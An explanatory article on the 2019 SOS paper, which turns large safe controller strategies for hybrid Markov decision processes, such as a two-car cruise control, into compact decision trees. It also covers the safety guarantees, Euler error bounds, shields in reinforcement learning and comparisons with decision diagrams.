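# Safe, Optimal and Small Strategies for Hybrid Markov Decision Processes: the 2019 SOS Paper by Ashok, Křetínský and Colleagues

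## Why computed controllers need to be made smaller

Controller synthesis is a branch of computer science in which an algorithm, rather than a programmer, works out how a machine should act. An engineer supplies a model of the machine and its surroundings, a safety requirement and a cost to keep low. The algorithm returns a strategy, also called a controller or policy, which lists the actions allowed in each situation in the model. A strategy can come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, but it is often enormous. In *SOS* (short for "safe, optimal and small"), Ashok, Křetínský and colleagues (2019) showed how to turn such a strategy into a small decision tree, made of yes/no tests on measured quantities, without losing the guarantee.

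Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger of the Technical University of Munich wrote the paper with Kim Guldstrand Larsen, Adrien Le Coënt and Jakob Haahr Taankvist of Aalborg University in Denmark. The paper extends Uppaal Stratego, a synthesis tool developed at Aalborg. They published it in September 2019 at QEST, a conference on the quantitative evaluation of systems.

### The cruise-control example

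The paper's running example is an adaptive cruise control for a car called Ego, which drives behind a car called Front. The controller sets Ego's acceleration but cannot control Front, so the model treats Front as part of the environment. Each car can accelerate at −2, 0 or 2 m/s² and can switch between these values instantly. Speeds range from 10 m/s in reverse to 20 m/s forward. Ego's sensors detect Front up to 200 m ahead. Beyond that distance, the model records only that Front is far away.

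The gap between the cars must never fall below 5 m. Within that limit, Ego should keep the gap, summed over a run, as small as possible. Larsen, Taankvist and their colleague Marius Mikučionis introduced the example in 2015, and in 2018 they and Le Coënt gave it a stronger safety guarantee.

Braking whenever in doubt would meet the safety requirement but do badly on the cost. A good controller must determine how late it can safely brake, which depends on the gap, both cars' speeds and Front's acceleration. In whole metres and whole metres per second, the gaps from 5 to 200 m and the 31 possible speeds of each car already give 188,356 combinations, not counting the accelerations.

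Uppaal Stratego's solution to the cruise-control problem is a list of 5,931,154 entries. Ashok and colleagues' slides for the paper show entries of this kind. One covers a gap of 101 m, with Ego reversing at 6 m/s and Front reversing at 4 m/s with an acceleration of −2 m/s². In this situation, Ego may take any of its three accelerations. Another covers a gap of 200 m, with Ego at 16 m/s and Front at 12 m/s. Its only instruction is to wait, because the controller has no choice to make at that moment.

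Only 304,752 of the entries, about one in twenty, involve a decision. Even without the others, the table would fill about 2.4 megabytes if each of the model's seven variables and the chosen action took one byte. That is more than many of the cheap microcontrollers in cars and appliances can store. An engineer also could not read 300,000 lines and say what the cruise control does. Other controllers can be similarly large. For a two-room flat with a heater in each room, Ashok and colleagues report a list of 1,924,708 entries, of which 509,715 involve a decision.

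*Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* (Larsen, 2019) explains why other ways to avoid storing a long list do not suit this problem. The controller could compute each action while the system runs. This has worked for floor heating and traffic lights, but it can be too slow for a cruise control, which may have to respond within milliseconds. A neural network could store an approximation of the strategy in little memory, but the approximation may easily destroy the safety guarantee. The remaining option is to compress the strategy itself, in a form whose errors, if any, can never make it unsafe.

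### The model

The authors describe the two cars as a hybrid Markov decision process. "Hybrid" means that the model mixes quantities that change smoothly, such as speed, with modes that change in jumps, such as Ego's acceleration setting. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation. Formally the process is a tuple (C, U, X, F, δ) with these parts:

| Part | Definition | In the cruise-control example |
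|---|---|---|
| C | a finite set of modes that the controller chooses between | Ego's accelerations: −2, 0, 2 m/s² |
| U | a finite set of modes of the environment | Front's accelerations: −2, 0, 2 m/s² |
| X | a finite tuple of real-valued variables | the gap and the two speeds |
| F | for each pair of modes (c, u), a function that takes a delay τ and the present values x and returns the values after τ | the equations of motion |
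| δ | for each configuration, a probability for each mode the environment may switch to | how likely Front is to brake, coast or speed up next |

A configuration γ = (c, u, x) fully describes the system at one moment by giving the controller's mode c, the environment's mode u and the values x of the variables. For the cars, F is given by the equations of motion for constant acceleration. If d is the gap, v and a are Ego's speed and acceleration, and w and b are Front's, then after a delay τ the speeds are v + aτ and w + bτ, and the gap is d + (w − v)τ + ½(b − a)τ², as long as neither car reaches its speed limit.

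A run of the system is a sequence of time periods, each of length P. For example, if P is one second, a period could start with the cars 60 m apart and both moving at 10 m/s, with Ego accelerating at 2 m/s² and Front holding its speed.

1. The variables evolve for one period while both modes stay fixed. Ego reaches 12 m/s, Front stays at 10 m/s and the gap shrinks to 59 m.
2. The environment switches to any mode to which δ gives a probability above zero. Suppose that Front starts to brake at −2 m/s².
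3. The controller switches to a mode that its strategy allows in the configuration that now holds, and the next period begins.

The controller chooses after Front has moved, so its choice can depend on whether Front is braking. It then has to keep that choice for a whole period.

At this point Ego can safely brake or coast, but not accelerate. In the worst case, Front keeps braking until it is reversing at 10 m/s. If Ego brakes immediately and keeps braking until it is reversing at the same speed, the equations of motion give a minimum gap of 38 m. If Ego coasts for one second before braking, the minimum gap is 16 m. If it accelerates for one second first, the cars collide however hard Ego brakes afterwards.

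A strategy σ assigns to each configuration γ a set σ(γ) of modes from C, the actions that the controller may take there. It needs no memory of earlier periods. In the configuration above, a strategy could allow braking and coasting but not acceleration. A strategy that may allow several actions is called permissive, while a deterministic strategy allows exactly one action in every configuration. A permissive strategy can record every safe choice so that a later step can pick the best one, and the whole method depends on this.

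### From the model to a tree

Uppaal Stratego goes from the model to its long list in three steps.

It first drops the probabilities from δ, keeping only which moves Front can make, so the model becomes a game against an opponent who may make any possible move. This loses no information needed for safety, since a strategy must be safe in every possible run, including those with unlikely moves.

A related tool, Uppaal Tiga, then solves the game and returns a permissive safe strategy, under which no run leaves the safe configurations.

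In the last step, Stratego restores the probabilities and searches for a deterministic strategy that has a low average cost and uses only the actions the safe strategy allows. The probabilities matter here because the average depends on how often Front brakes. Stratego searches by reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error over many simulated runs. Where both braking and coasting are safe, the learner will tend to settle on coasting, which keeps Ego closer to Front. Even poor training cannot make the result unsafe, because the learner can choose only safe actions.

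The extension by Ashok and colleagues, Stratego+, adds decision trees to this process in two places, which gives two routes from the safe strategy to a small controller:

- **Exact route:** safe strategy → learned strategy → exact tree.
- **Pruned route:** safe strategy → pruned tree → newly learned strategy → exact tree.

On the exact route, Stratego works as before, and a tree-learning algorithm then rewrites the learned strategy as a tree that gives the same answer in every listed configuration, so the controller's safety and performance are unchanged. For the cruise control, the tree has 2,713 nodes.

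The pruned route aims for a still smaller controller, even if that controller performs worse. The algorithm first builds a deliberately coarse tree of the permissive safe strategy. This tree allows fewer actions than the original strategy, but all of them are safe. Stratego then learns a new optimized strategy using only the remaining actions, and the algorithm turns that strategy into an exact tree. In the paper's example, which is much like the one above, the safe strategy allows braking and coasting, but pruning removes coasting, so Ego has to brake and drops further behind than safety requires.

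Pruning has to come before the learning, because Stratego's learning leaves only one action for each configuration. If one branch of the tree then prescribes braking and its neighbour prescribes coasting, merging them would mean using an action in places where the strategy does not allow it.

Both routes produce a tree, which the authors convert into nested if-statements that an engineer can load onto an embedded chip.

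### Křetínský's case for guarantees

Křetínský has explained his reasons for this kind of work in several interviews, though none is about the SOS paper in particular. He told Fojtů (2018), in *Informatik z Muni se vydal do Mnichova. Je mezi top výzkumníky*, that today's programs are too complex for a person to check properly and hard even for a computer to check. He added that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, since any hardware can break. In a later interview by Petrovičová, *MU's multi-graduate directs research in the field of verification*, he argued that machine-learning techniques cannot ensure the quality of AI-based systems without classical theory, including verification, and he called the concept of explainable AI extremely vague. In *MU will host its 15th ERC grant*, Masaryk University's announcement of the European Research Council grant he received after returning to Brno,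 he said that an AI with unrestricted control over a car's fuel consumption would drive more economically than any human, but nobody could guarantee that it drove safely. Restricting the AI restores the guarantee but makes the car less economical. Stratego likewise ensures safety first and then optimizes, but for distance rather than fuel. He also wanted people to be able to read controllers, because after an accident someone must be able to say why the car decided as it did and that the decision was right.

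The institutions around him sometimes make the case more strongly. The Neuron Foundation's profile, *Jan Křetínský*, says that testing a system a few times is not enough and that the goal is to eliminate potential problems entirely, with mathematical precision. His own remark about hardware is more careful, because a proof about a model of two cars does not cover a broken sensor. The grant funds InOVationCS, which runs from June 2025 to May 2030. According to the project's official objective on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, systems built on machine learning are harder to verify because they are black boxes, and are not explainable enough for responsible deployment. The project's web page at Masaryk University, *Intelligence-Oriented Verification&Controller Synthesis*, lists automatic cruise control alongside the pacemaker as a device that must do its job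 safely in all possible situations. The 2019 paper argues more modestly that short, simple code fits on a device with little memory and is easier for engineers to maintain, debug and trace back to its requirements.

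## What makes a strategy safe

A strategy for the cruise control is safe if Ego always stays at least 5 m from Front, whatever Front does. Ashok and colleagues define this formally using a set S of safe configurations, which here contains every configuration with a gap of at least 5 m. A strategy is safe with respect to S if every configuration on every run it permits lies in S. This includes the configuration after each of the three steps of a period and every configuration the system passes through between two decisions, after any delay τ ≤ P.

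The moments between decisions matter because the gap can dip during them. Suppose the gap is 5 m, Ego drives at 12 m/s and Front at 10 m/s, and Ego brakes while Front accelerates. After t seconds the gap is 5 − 2t + 2t² metres. It falls to 4.5 m after half a second and returns to 5 m after one second. A strategy that permits this is unsafe, although checking the gap only at whole seconds would miss the dip.

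### Why the probabilities drop out

Stratego can ignore the probabilities at this stage because a safe strategy must be safe in every possible run, even one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Only a probability of zero would matter, because it would remove a move from the model.

For the same reason, requiring that no unsafe run exists is equivalent here to requiring that unsafe runs have probability zero. A run that becomes unsafe does so after finitely many moves by Front, each with probability above zero, so the product of those probabilities is also above zero.

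This leaves a timed game, which Uppaal Tiga can solve. A timed game has a finite set of modes, clocks that measure time, and moves that belong to either the controller or its opponent. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues (2007), in *UPPAAL-Tiga*, presented the tool as the first efficient one for such games. Given a safety objective, it searches for a strategy that keeps the system out of bad states regardless of which moves the opponent makes and when. If no such strategy exists, the tool can prove this by producing a winning strategy for the opponent.

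For the two cars, the objective is written `control: A[] dist > 5`, meaning that a safe strategy must always keep the distance above 5 m. In the version of the model on Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* page, Ego chooses its acceleration first, and Front then chooses its own for the same second. This makes Front a stronger opponent than in the formal definition, where the controller moves last. When Ego chooses its accelerations at random, the cars come within 5 m in about 85% of 100-second runs.

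### How late Ego can brake

An action is safe if Ego can still avoid every unsafe configuration afterwards, whatever Front does. Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s. In the worst case, as in the earlier example, Front brakes until it reverses at 10 m/s, which takes ten seconds here. Ego's best response is to do the same. We only need to work out which actions Ego can safely take in the first second, before it starts to brake.

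| Ego's first second | Gap lost in that second | Gap lost over the next 9 s | Gap lost until Ego matches Front | Total | Gap needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 5 m |
| holds its speed | 1 m | 18 m | 1 m | 20 m | about 25 m |
| accelerates | 2 m | 36 m | 4 m | 42 m | about 47 m |

If Ego holds its speed, it is at 10 m/s after one second while Front is down to 8 m/s. Both cars then brake equally hard, so Ego stays 2 m/s faster for nine seconds and the gap between them shrinks by 18 m. One second's delay has such a large effect because Front can keep braking for so long.

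At these speeds, Ego can safely take any action when the gap is above about 47 m. Between 25 and 47 m it may brake or hold its speed, and between 5 and 25 m it must brake. The permissive safe strategy records the set of safe actions for every combination of speed and gap.

A game solver reaches the same result without a formula for braking distances. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, state the condition that it has to satisfy. The winning configurations are the largest set W such that

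W = S ∩ {γ : some action a exists for which every possible successor of γ lies in W}.

One way to find W is to start with all of S and delete, in rounds, every configuration from which no action is sure to stay inside the set. Take Ego at 10 m/s and Front at 8 m/s. The first round deletes a gap of 6 m, because it can shrink to 4 m within a second even if Ego brakes. The second round deletes a gap of 8 m, because it can shrink to 6 m with the same difference in speed. The tenth round deletes a gap of 23 m, but no round deletes 24 m, which is the gap that remains if Ego holds its speed for one second from 25 m. This agrees with the table. The strategy then allows exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

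A safe strategy can still be a poor cruise control. Ego, the controlled car, may stand still or drive backwards, since both can be safe. Researchers at Aalborg University found that its average distance from the car in front after 100 seconds was 138 m under the safe strategy, compared with 24 m once Stratego had learned a strategy for staying close.

### What the guarantee rests on

The claim that the finished controller is safe needs four premises:

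1. Everything that the real cars can do is also possible in the model.
2. The whole-number bounds used in the game enclose the continuous motion in the model.
3. Uppaal Tiga solves the game correctly.
4. Later steps only remove actions from the safe strategy, and they always leave at least one.

The easiest thing to doubt is whether the model matches the road. In the model, both cars brake at no more than 2 m/s² and change their acceleration instantly. Real cars can brake several times harder. If Front could brake at 4 m/s² and Ego only at 2 m/s², the gap would shrink by 50 m from equal speeds of 10 m/s, even if Ego braked immediately. The strategy above, which lets Ego hold its speed at a gap of 30 m, would then lead to a crash. A third car that cuts in could also put Ego in a configuration from which no strategy is safe. Further computation on the original model would not reveal either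 problem.

A bug in the solver could produce an unsafe strategy. Aalborg University checks its strategy with simulations and further queries, which would probably expose a gross error. But these checks run in Uppaal, and Uppaal Tiga is built on the same code, so they are not fully independent of the solver. Running out of memory is less dangerous, because the solver then returns no strategy.

Removing actions from a safe strategy keeps it safe, as long as at least one action remains in every configuration. Let σ be a safe strategy, and let σ′ be a strategy such that σ′(γ) is a non-empty subset of σ(γ) for every configuration γ. σ allows every move the controller makes under σ′, so every run under σ′ is also a run under σ and is therefore safe. This holds however σ′ is obtained, whether by reinforcement learning, by simplifying a decision tree or by hand.

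If a step removes every action in some configuration, the subset is empty there, so the controller has no instruction and the proof no longer applies. Ashok and colleagues point out that their algorithm can detect this while it builds the tree. They also keep only pure actions, those that the original strategy allows in every configuration in a leaf. Choosing by majority, as is usual in machine learning, could add an action that is unsafe in some of those configurations.

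### Enclosing the motion between decisions

Uppaal Tiga can handle clocks and integers, but not gaps and speeds that vary continuously. The game therefore has to track an interval with whole-number bounds for each such quantity. The true value must always stay within that interval, and showing that it does requires a separate method.

Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate a differential equation, assumes that the present rate of change persists for a short time. From a starting point x̃, the approximate position after t seconds is x̃ + t·f(x̃), where f gives the rate of change. By itself this comes with no guarantee. Le Coënt, De Vuyst and colleagues (2017), in *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method*, added one. They proved that if the true starting point lies within a distance δ of x̃, the true position after t seconds lies in a ball around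 the approximate one, and they gave a formula for its radius δ(t). The formula uses three constants:

- L limits how much the rate of change differs between two points: ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖y − x‖.
- C is the largest value of L‖f(x)‖ in the safe set.
- λ limits how quickly two nearby trajectories separate: ⟨f(y) − f(x), y − x⟩ ≤ λ‖y − x‖², where ⟨·,·⟩ is the scalar product.

If λ is negative, the radius satisfies

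δ(t)² = δ²e^(λt) + (C²/λ²)·(t² + 2t/λ + (2/λ²)(1 − e^(λt))).

The first term is the initial uncertainty, which shrinks if λ is negative because the trajectories converge. If λ is positive, it grows by a factor of e^(3λt) in the squared radius. The second term is the error from treating a curve as a straight line. For the two cars λ is about 0.7, because a small error in a speed causes a growing error in the gap. Splitting a period into several shorter Euler steps tightens the bounds.

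Larsen, Le Coënt and their colleagues adapted the method to Uppaal Tiga in 2018, and the SOS paper uses their version. It replaces the exact values with lower and upper bounds that hold throughout a period, rounding the lower ones down and the upper ones up. The opponent can make any move that is possible for some values between the bounds, so the game includes every run of the original model. It also includes some extra runs, which can make the strategy too cautious but not unsafe.

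This reasoning depends on correct constants. Le Coënt and colleagues compute theirs with a numerical optimization routine, which can return a local maximum and miss a larger value elsewhere. If it does, the ball is too small and the theorem does not apply. The equations for the two cars are simple enough to work the constants out by hand, but the danger is greater for complicated systems.

### The price of safety between decisions

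Ashok and colleagues report results for the cruise control with and without the Euler bounds. Without the bounds, the strategy is safe only at the moments when it makes a decision.

| | Safe at decisions only | Safe at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 5 | 7 |
| Entries in the list | 1,790,034 | 5,931,154 |
| Entries that involve a decision | 308,216 | 304,752 |
| Aggregated distance | 1,855 | 2,627 |

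The list more than triples, but the part that involves a decision shrinks slightly, so the stronger guarantee hardly affects what the controller has to store. It does affect driving, raising the aggregated distance (the gap summed over a run) by 42%.

The dips are too small to explain this. With accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s², the gap can fall at most half a metre below the smaller of its values at two successive decisions. If those values are whole numbers, as in Aalborg's model, an extra metre of distance at each decision would be enough to cover the dips. The more likely causes are bounds that are wider than necessary and a larger model that makes learning harder. The published figures do not separate their effects.

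Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, raise a more serious objection. They tried the Euler method on a pond that holds back storm water, where the controller sets the outflow and the environment determines how hard it rains. The error bounds grew so fast that the computer could no longer store them as integers, so the theorem still held but was useless in practice. They suspect that the ball's shape is the cause, because it assigns the same error to every variable. The ball allows for an error in the rainfall even when it is not raining and the rainfall is exactly zero, and errors in one variable spread to the others.

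Their alternative applies when the differential equations have a closed-form solution. It computes this solution from each corner of the box formed by the current bounds, finds any minimum or maximum within the period, and rounds outwards. Each variable gets its own bounds. In the cruise control example, these bounds touch the true gap in every period, so they could not be tighter. The Euler method needed about 60 steps per period to come close.

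Goorden and colleagues compared the two safe strategies for the cruise control, using five Euler steps per period, and found that tighter bounds had little effect on the smallest distance permitted at each difference in speed. They did not measure the aggregated distance, so the 42% remains unexplained. Synthesizing either strategy required a server with 100 GB of memory. For the pond, the new method made a guaranteed controller possible, but only for a limited time ahead. A laptop computed one for five hours of weather in two minutes, with 4.6 GB of memory, but six hours was too much even for a cluster with 200 GB.

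### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that confines an agent to safe actions. Brorholt and colleagues trace the term to work by Bloem and others. Uppaal Stratego uses its permissive safe strategy as a shield.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that such a shield is appealing because its decisions depend only on the current state, yet it makes the whole run safe within the assumed model and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe agent alone once the requirement allows some probability of failure. In their example, chance leads the agent into one of two branches, each with a risky option, and the probability of failure may not exceed one half. An agent that takes the risk in only one branch meets the requirement,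 while an agent that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield's decisions depend only on the current branch, so it must treat both agents the same way there, and either let the second agent fail or block the first. The SOS method avoids this problem because it allows no probability of failure.

Computing an absolutely safe shield can still be too hard, because for many hybrid systems no algorithm can determine exactly which configurations are reachable. Brorholt and colleagues estimate reachability by simulation. They divide the configurations into small cells, simulate one period from evenly spaced points in each cell, and record where each simulation ends up. Then they solve the resulting game. The simulations can miss moves that the opponent has, so the shield is not guaranteed to be safe. The Euler method errs in the opposite direction, because its bounds can give the opponent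 moves that do not exist.

In their tests on a model where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, a shield built with two sample points per dimension let an unsafe run through. With four, they found no violation in a million runs by an agent that acted at random, which gives 99% confidence that at least 99.9999% of such runs are safe. On a finer grid, the method took 19 minutes with four points per dimension. Building a shield that was safe by construction took 41 hours with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses all reachable configurations.

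For the cruise control, the lower end of the confidence interval was 99.9995%, so the data are consistent with as many as one unsafe run in 200,000. If each run lasts two minutes, that is one unsafe run in roughly 6,700 hours of driving, which would be far too many for a fleet of cars. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues have since built the method into Uppaal (*Uppaal Coshy*, 2025), but it can still miss rare behaviour.

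Brorholt and colleagues distinguish pre-shielding, where the shield is in place before the agent learns, from post-shielding, where it is added afterwards. A pre-shielded agent, like Stratego's, can choose only safe actions during training. A post-shielded agent learns without restriction, and the shield replaces its unsafe actions once the agent is in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the terms slightly differently. Its pre-shield acts before the agent selects each action, and its post-shield acts after.

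Pre-shielded and post-shielded agents are both safe if the shield is correct, but they do not perform equally well. In the cruise control of Brorholt and colleagues, the pre-shielded agent had a cost of 6,912 and the post-shielded one 11,371, where lower is better. An agent trained without a shield may learn a plan that depends on driving dangerously close to Front, and it can drive badly when the shield then blocks part of that plan. Choosing the replacement actions to minimize cost only reduced the post-shielded agent's cost to 10,768, and the shield intervened 29% more often. Larger penalties for unsafe behaviour during training made violations rarer but did not guarantee safety.

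## What makes a strategy small, and whether small means understandable

A strategy's list can be shortened because many of its entries repeat the same action. When both cars drive at 10 m/s, Ego has to brake at every gap from 5 m to just under 25 m, so a single test on the gap can replace twenty entries. Decision-tree learning finds such tests automatically.

### Learning a tree from the list

Each inner node of the tree tests one variable against a constant, such as "gap ≤ 20 m", and each leaf holds a set of actions. To choose an action, the controller starts at the top and follows the test results down to a leaf.

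The learning algorithm begins with all configurations in one node. It tries every possible test and keeps the one whose two resulting groups have the lowest total entropy, a measure of disagreement. For a set X of configurations, Ashok and colleagues use the entropy

H(X) = −Σₐ [pₐ log₂ pₐ + (1 − pₐ) log₂(1 − pₐ)],

where pₐ is the share of configurations in X that allow action a. (Their footnote omits the minus sign.) An action adds nothing to the sum if all the configurations allow it or if none do, and it adds 1 if exactly half do.

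Suppose the list had only five configurations, all with both cars at 10 m/s. At gaps of 10 and 20 m Ego may only brake, at 30 and 40 m it may also hold its speed, and at 50 m it may also accelerate. The algorithm has four tests to compare:

| Test | Entropy where true | Entropy where false | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap ≤ 10 m | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| gap ≤ 20 m | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| gap ≤ 30 m | 0.92 | 1 | 1.92 |
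| gap ≤ 40 m | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm picks "gap ≤ 20 m". The two configurations with small gaps have the same actions, so they form a leaf. The algorithm then splits the other three with "gap ≤ 40 m", after which all configurations within each leaf have the same actions and every leaf has zero entropy. The finished tree has five nodes, two tests and three leaves. Because the algorithm looks only one split ahead, it may miss the smallest possible tree. Finding that tree is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

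Machine-learning software often stops splitting earlier and labels mixed leaves by majority vote. Ashok and colleagues show the danger with a leaf that holds ten configurations and has the label [(0, 10), (2, 8), (9, 1)]. Each pair gives the number of configurations that disallow an action, followed by the number that allow it. A majority vote would allow the first two actions, although the second is unsafe in two configurations. Keeping only actions that are safe in all ten leaves just the first, and loses the second even in the eight configurations where it is safe. An exact tree avoids this loss because the leaf still has an entropy of 1.19, so the algorithm keeps splitting it.

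A tree that reproduces every entry in Stratego's list keeps the strategy's safety guarantee. In most machine learning, growing a tree this far would be overfitting, because the examples are a noisy sample and a tree that fits them exactly also fits the noise and does badly on new cases. Stratego's list contains the whole strategy without any noise, so this problem does not arise. The tree also returns actions for configurations that are not on the list. Those actions are not guaranteed to be safe, but this does no harm as long as the real system stays within the model.

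### How much smaller the trees are

Ashok and colleagues compared their trees with binary decision diagrams, a standard way to store large yes/no functions. Like the trees, the diagrams consist of yes/no tests, but each test examines a single bit. A gap of 101 m becomes 01100101, so a comparison such as "gap ≤ 25 m" takes several tests. Every path has to test the bits in the same order, but the diagram can merge identical parts that a tree has to repeat. The order of the bits strongly affects the size, and finding the best order is again NP-complete. The authors therefore built 40 diagrams for each model, starting each from a random order and improving that order with a standard heuristic.

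| | Full list | Entries that involve a decision | Decision diagram: smallest / median / largest | Exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5,931,154 | 304,752 | 3,470 / 4,728 / 4,742 | 2,713 |
| Two tanks | 23,182 | 23,182 | 65 / 69 / 91 | 1 |
| Two rooms | 1,924,708 | 509,715 | 16,370 / 20,214 / 25,909 | 487 |

The cruise-control tree has about 2,200 times fewer nodes than the full list has entries, but most of those entries are just instructions to wait. A fairer comparison counts only the entries that involve a decision, and the tree is about 112 times smaller than that list. At four bytes per test and one per leaf, the tree's 1,356 tests and 1,357 leaves would fill about 7 kilobytes, while the table of decisions needs 2.4 megabytes.

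The authors claim reductions of up to three orders of magnitude. The two-room flat supports this even on the stricter count, with a factor of about 1,050. The two-tank result means little, though it looks more impressive. In that model the controller opens and closes two valves to keep the water levels within limits, and Stratego's strategy prescribes the same setting in every listed configuration. A tree needs only one leaf to record that, while a diagram needs about 69 nodes, mainly because it must also rule out bit patterns that do not correspond to any valid configuration and action.

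The tree is 1.7 times smaller than the median decision diagram for the cruise control and 42 times smaller for the two rooms. Ashok and colleagues describe the second figure as two orders of magnitude, although that would mean a factor of 100. Building and reordering a single diagram also took roughly ten times as long as learning a tree.

Ashok and colleagues' slides for the conference talk list a second pair of cruise-control results, with trees of 1,005 and 1,025 nodes. These come from shorter lists, of 817,278 and 1,140,756 entries, but the number of entries that involve a decision is similar or higher, at 295,970 and 414,899. The slides include no explanation for the difference. The most likely explanation is a later version of the model, which would mean that the compression factor for the cruise control ranges from about 110 to 400 depending on how the model is written. One figure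 on the slides is probably a mistake. The diagram for the larger of the two new lists has 2,667 nodes on the main slide but 4,728 on a backup slide, and 4,728 is the median for the old model.

Three models are also too few to show that trees generally beat diagrams. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool that turns controllers from several synthesis programs into trees, and tested it on ten case studies. Exact trees with simple tests were smaller in five of them, including two where the diagram was not ready after three hours, and diagrams were smaller in the other five. For a building with ten rooms, the tree had 17,297 nodes and the diagram 1,012. Some controllers do not compress well. An aircraft controller with 2,135,056 entries became a tree of 913,857 nodes.

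### From small to readable

A tree of 2,713 nodes is too large for anyone to take in as a whole, but an engineer can still follow a single decision, because the path from the top to a leaf may be short. In a perfectly balanced tree with 1,357 leaves, no path would need more than 11 tests. Following a path could help someone reconstruct why a car braked at a particular moment, but it wouldn't explain how the car drives in general.

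For the second purpose, Ashok and colleagues built a cruise-control tree by hand with only 25 nodes. It applies the worst-case calculation of how late Ego can brake. Ego accelerates for the next second if that is safe, otherwise holds its speed if that is safe, and otherwise brakes. Anyone who knows how braking distances work can follow and check this.

A test in the 2,713-node learned tree compares one measured number with a constant, while a test in the 25-node hand-built tree can contain a formula for motion under constant acceleration. Much of the hand-built tree's complexity is therefore in its tests rather than in its number of nodes. A hand-built tree is also not guaranteed to be safe until it has been compared with the safe strategy, which a computer can do by going through the list.

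The example suggests that people understand a controller when its tests use concepts they already have, such as the distance needed to stop. It does not show that people understand the learned trees, and Ashok and colleagues ran no study with human readers. They relied on earlier arguments that decision trees are readable, and left a closer examination of readability for hybrid systems to future work.

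### Simpler by giving up choices

The 2020 tool dtControl made trees much smaller in a different way. When a permissive strategy allows several actions, the tool can pick whichever makes the tree simplest. Its method, MaxFreq, counts how often each action occurs among the configurations in a node. It then assigns each configuration the most frequent of its allowed actions, picks a test that splits the configurations into two groups, and repeats the count in each.

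In the building with ten rooms, only two of which have heaters, standard learning gave a permissive tree with 8,648 tests, while MaxFreq gave a tree with only three tests. These three tests compare the temperatures in two rooms with 20.625 degrees, so Ashok and colleagues concluded that the building needs temperature sensors only in those two rooms. The small tree made the strategy easier to understand, since nobody could have read this off a list of 26,244 entries.

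For the cruise control, MaxFreq produces a controller that is safe and easy to understand but useless as a cruise control. Its tree has three nodes, while the exact tree for the permissive strategy has 987. In the example with five configurations above, braking is the only action that all five allow, so MaxFreq would choose braking everywhere and produce a single leaf. Something similar happens with the full strategy. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) explain in *dtControl 2.0* that the three-node controller slows down until it reaches its minimum speed.

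They wrote that the 987-node tree was "still too large to be explained". Their new version of the tool therefore lets users supply knowledge about the system. A user can enter a formula with unknown constants, such as d + (v₀ − v_f)·c₀ > c₁, where d is the gap and v₀ and v_f are the two speeds. The tool then searches for constants that give a good split. The user can also choose the test at any node by hand, or discard part of a finished tree and have the tool learn it again.

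The permissive cruise-control strategy fits in an 11-node tree when the tests are derived from the equations of motion. The first test is whether Ego can safely accelerate for one second, and the next is whether it can safely hold its speed. Most of the remaining nodes deal with the minimum and maximum speeds. Unlike the three-node tree, this one keeps every action the original strategy allowed, so a later step can still optimize the driving.

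Small trees also exposed a bug in the cruise control model: the controller slowed down when Front was far away, which made no sense. The 2020 paper credits the discovery to a tree with very few nodes, while the 2021 paper credits it to the 11-node tree. This is better evidence of understanding than a node count, because someone learned something true and unexpected by reading a controller. But the readers were the tool's developers, who knew the model well.

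The 2021 tests also covered 19 controllers from probabilistic model checking, where software computes how likely a system is to meet its requirements. Trees were the smallest representation in 14 of the 19 cases according to the paper's table, or 13 according to its text. A tree saves no space when nearly every configuration needs its own action, and in two cases both the tree and the diagram had more nodes than the original list had entries.

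### Merging what repeats

Binary decision diagrams can share a group of tests that a tree would have to repeat, but they work on unreadable bits. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, combine this sharing with a tree's readable tests. They learn an ordinary tree, then build a diagram from its tests, such as "temperature ≤ 19", so that identical parts can merge. Putting the tests in a fixed order can create impossible paths, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20, so the method removes them. It simplifies the diagram further by ignoring its answers for configurations not on the list.

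On 25 controllers, the new diagrams had on average 77% fewer tests than bit-level diagrams and 16% fewer than trees. Most of the 16% comes from one case, the building with ten rooms, where the tree had 8,648 tests and the diagram had 344. Without that case, the average reduction over trees is about 4%. The diagrams were smaller than the trees in eight cases, the same size in eight and larger in nine. For the cruise control, the tree had 493 tests and the diagram had 17 fewer.

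The authors argue that merging also makes a controller easier to understand, just as avoiding duplicate code makes software easier to understand. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. Merging also has a drawback, because a reader who reaches a shared part can no longer tell from its position which conditions led there.

Uppaal Coshy, which Brorholt and colleagues use to compute shields by simulation, starts from a grid instead of a list. Its compression algorithm extends a cell into a larger box, one step at a time. The algorithm takes a step only if all cells in the box allow the same actions, the box overlaps no finished box, and it does not cut another region into pieces that would need two boxes. The boxes then become the leaves of a decision tree. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the grid, so compression adds no errors beyond any the simulations may have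 caused.

For the bouncing ball, this reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes in under a minute. In half of those cells the ball has already stopped, which is unsafe by definition, so the total again overstates how much there was to compress. The other models shrank from 136,800 cells to 571 boxes, from 40,000 to 60, and from 168 to 24.

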